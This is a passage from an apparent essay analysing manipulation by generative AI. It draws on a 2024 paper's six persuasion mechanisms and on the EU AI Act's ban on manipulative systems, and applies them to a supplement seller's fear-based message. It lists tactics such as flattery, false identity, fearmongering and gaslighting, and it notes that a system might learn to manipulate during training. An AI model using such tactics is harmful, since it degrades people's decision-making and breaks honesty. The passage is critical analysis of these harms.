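The seller's nighttime message is harder to fix because it works only through pressure. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes harm from the outcome of persuasion from harm from the process. A truthful argument for dieting can have a bad outcome if the reader is already underweight. Manipulation causes process harm by weakening a person's ability to decide, even if the decision turns out well. The paper concentrates on process harm partly because harmful outcomes are sometimes hard to foresee.

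They group the ways AI can persuade into six mechanisms:

- **Trust and rapport**, built through politeness, flattery, mirroring or claims of shared interests
- **Anthropomorphism**, such as a human name or simulated feelings
- **Personalization**, which adapts a message to someone's views, mood or personality
- **Deception and lack of transparency**, including false expertise and false identity
- **Manipulative strategies**, such as fearmongering, pressure to conform, threats, scapegoating and gaslighting
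- **Changes to the choice environment**, such as defaults, decoy options, anchoring and cherry-picked facts

Most of these work best when a chatbot talks to its target directly and adjusts to each reply. The framework also covers text that a person forwards unchanged, so it applies to persuasion requests. Simulated feelings matter less, though, when the daughter sends the message under her own name.

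Some mechanisms are more suspect than others. El-Sayed and colleagues see little inherent harm in personalization, since a good reason for one reader may be irrelevant to another. It becomes dangerous when combined with something else, such as frightening messages sent to someone prone to anxiety. The seller combines personalization and fear by targeting insomniacs at their worst hour and telling them they are failing their children.

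The list would make a poor filter. "Most of your neighbors have already voted" applies pressure to conform, but it may be true and useful to know. By their definition, an output is manipulative only if it exploits biases or misrepresents information in a way likely to degrade the reader's decision-making. The definition depends mostly on that last condition, which nobody can judge from the words alone. They also concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice, and give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound research and shames the client about their body in the same conversation.

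EU law has a ban on manipulation that doesn't depend on a purchase. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has prohibited certain manipulative AI systems, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban applies if four conditions are all met:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
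3. The techniques aim to distort people's behavior materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. This causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The third condition closely follows the UCPD's general clause, but it applies to "persons" rather than consumers and to any decision rather than only transactional ones. The daughter's letter requires these same changes. Legislators also added a threshold of significant harm to keep the wider ban from covering everything.

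The European Commission interpreted the article in guidelines published in February 2025, which don't bind courts. Under the guidelines, the harm may be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and its significance depends on factors such as its severity, scale and duration and the vulnerability of the people affected. A system can fall under the ban even if nobody meant it to manipulate, for instance if it learned to manipulate during training. The ban does not cover lawful persuasion, which is transparent and respects a person's autonomy.

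The ban probably doesn't cover the seller's message. The message may well meet the third condition, but losing €19.90 is hardly significant harm, unless the message leads many sick people to put off treatment. It is also unclear whether an assistant "deploys" a technique when it writes a draft that a person later sends. The AI Act doesn't impose its duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so it doesn't bind the daughter or a controlling partner. The developer remains subject to the ban, but a general assistant that sometimes writes a cruel letter is very different from a system built to manipulate.

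Developers' own rules go further. Anthropic prohibits products that use manipulative techniques to distort behavior by impairing decision-making, even when the harm is not significant. It also forbids using Claude to intimidate or humiliate people. For the supplement, an assistant could keep the true and relevant point that poor sleep makes people short-tempered with their families, drop the accusation, and suggest sending the message at ten in the morning.
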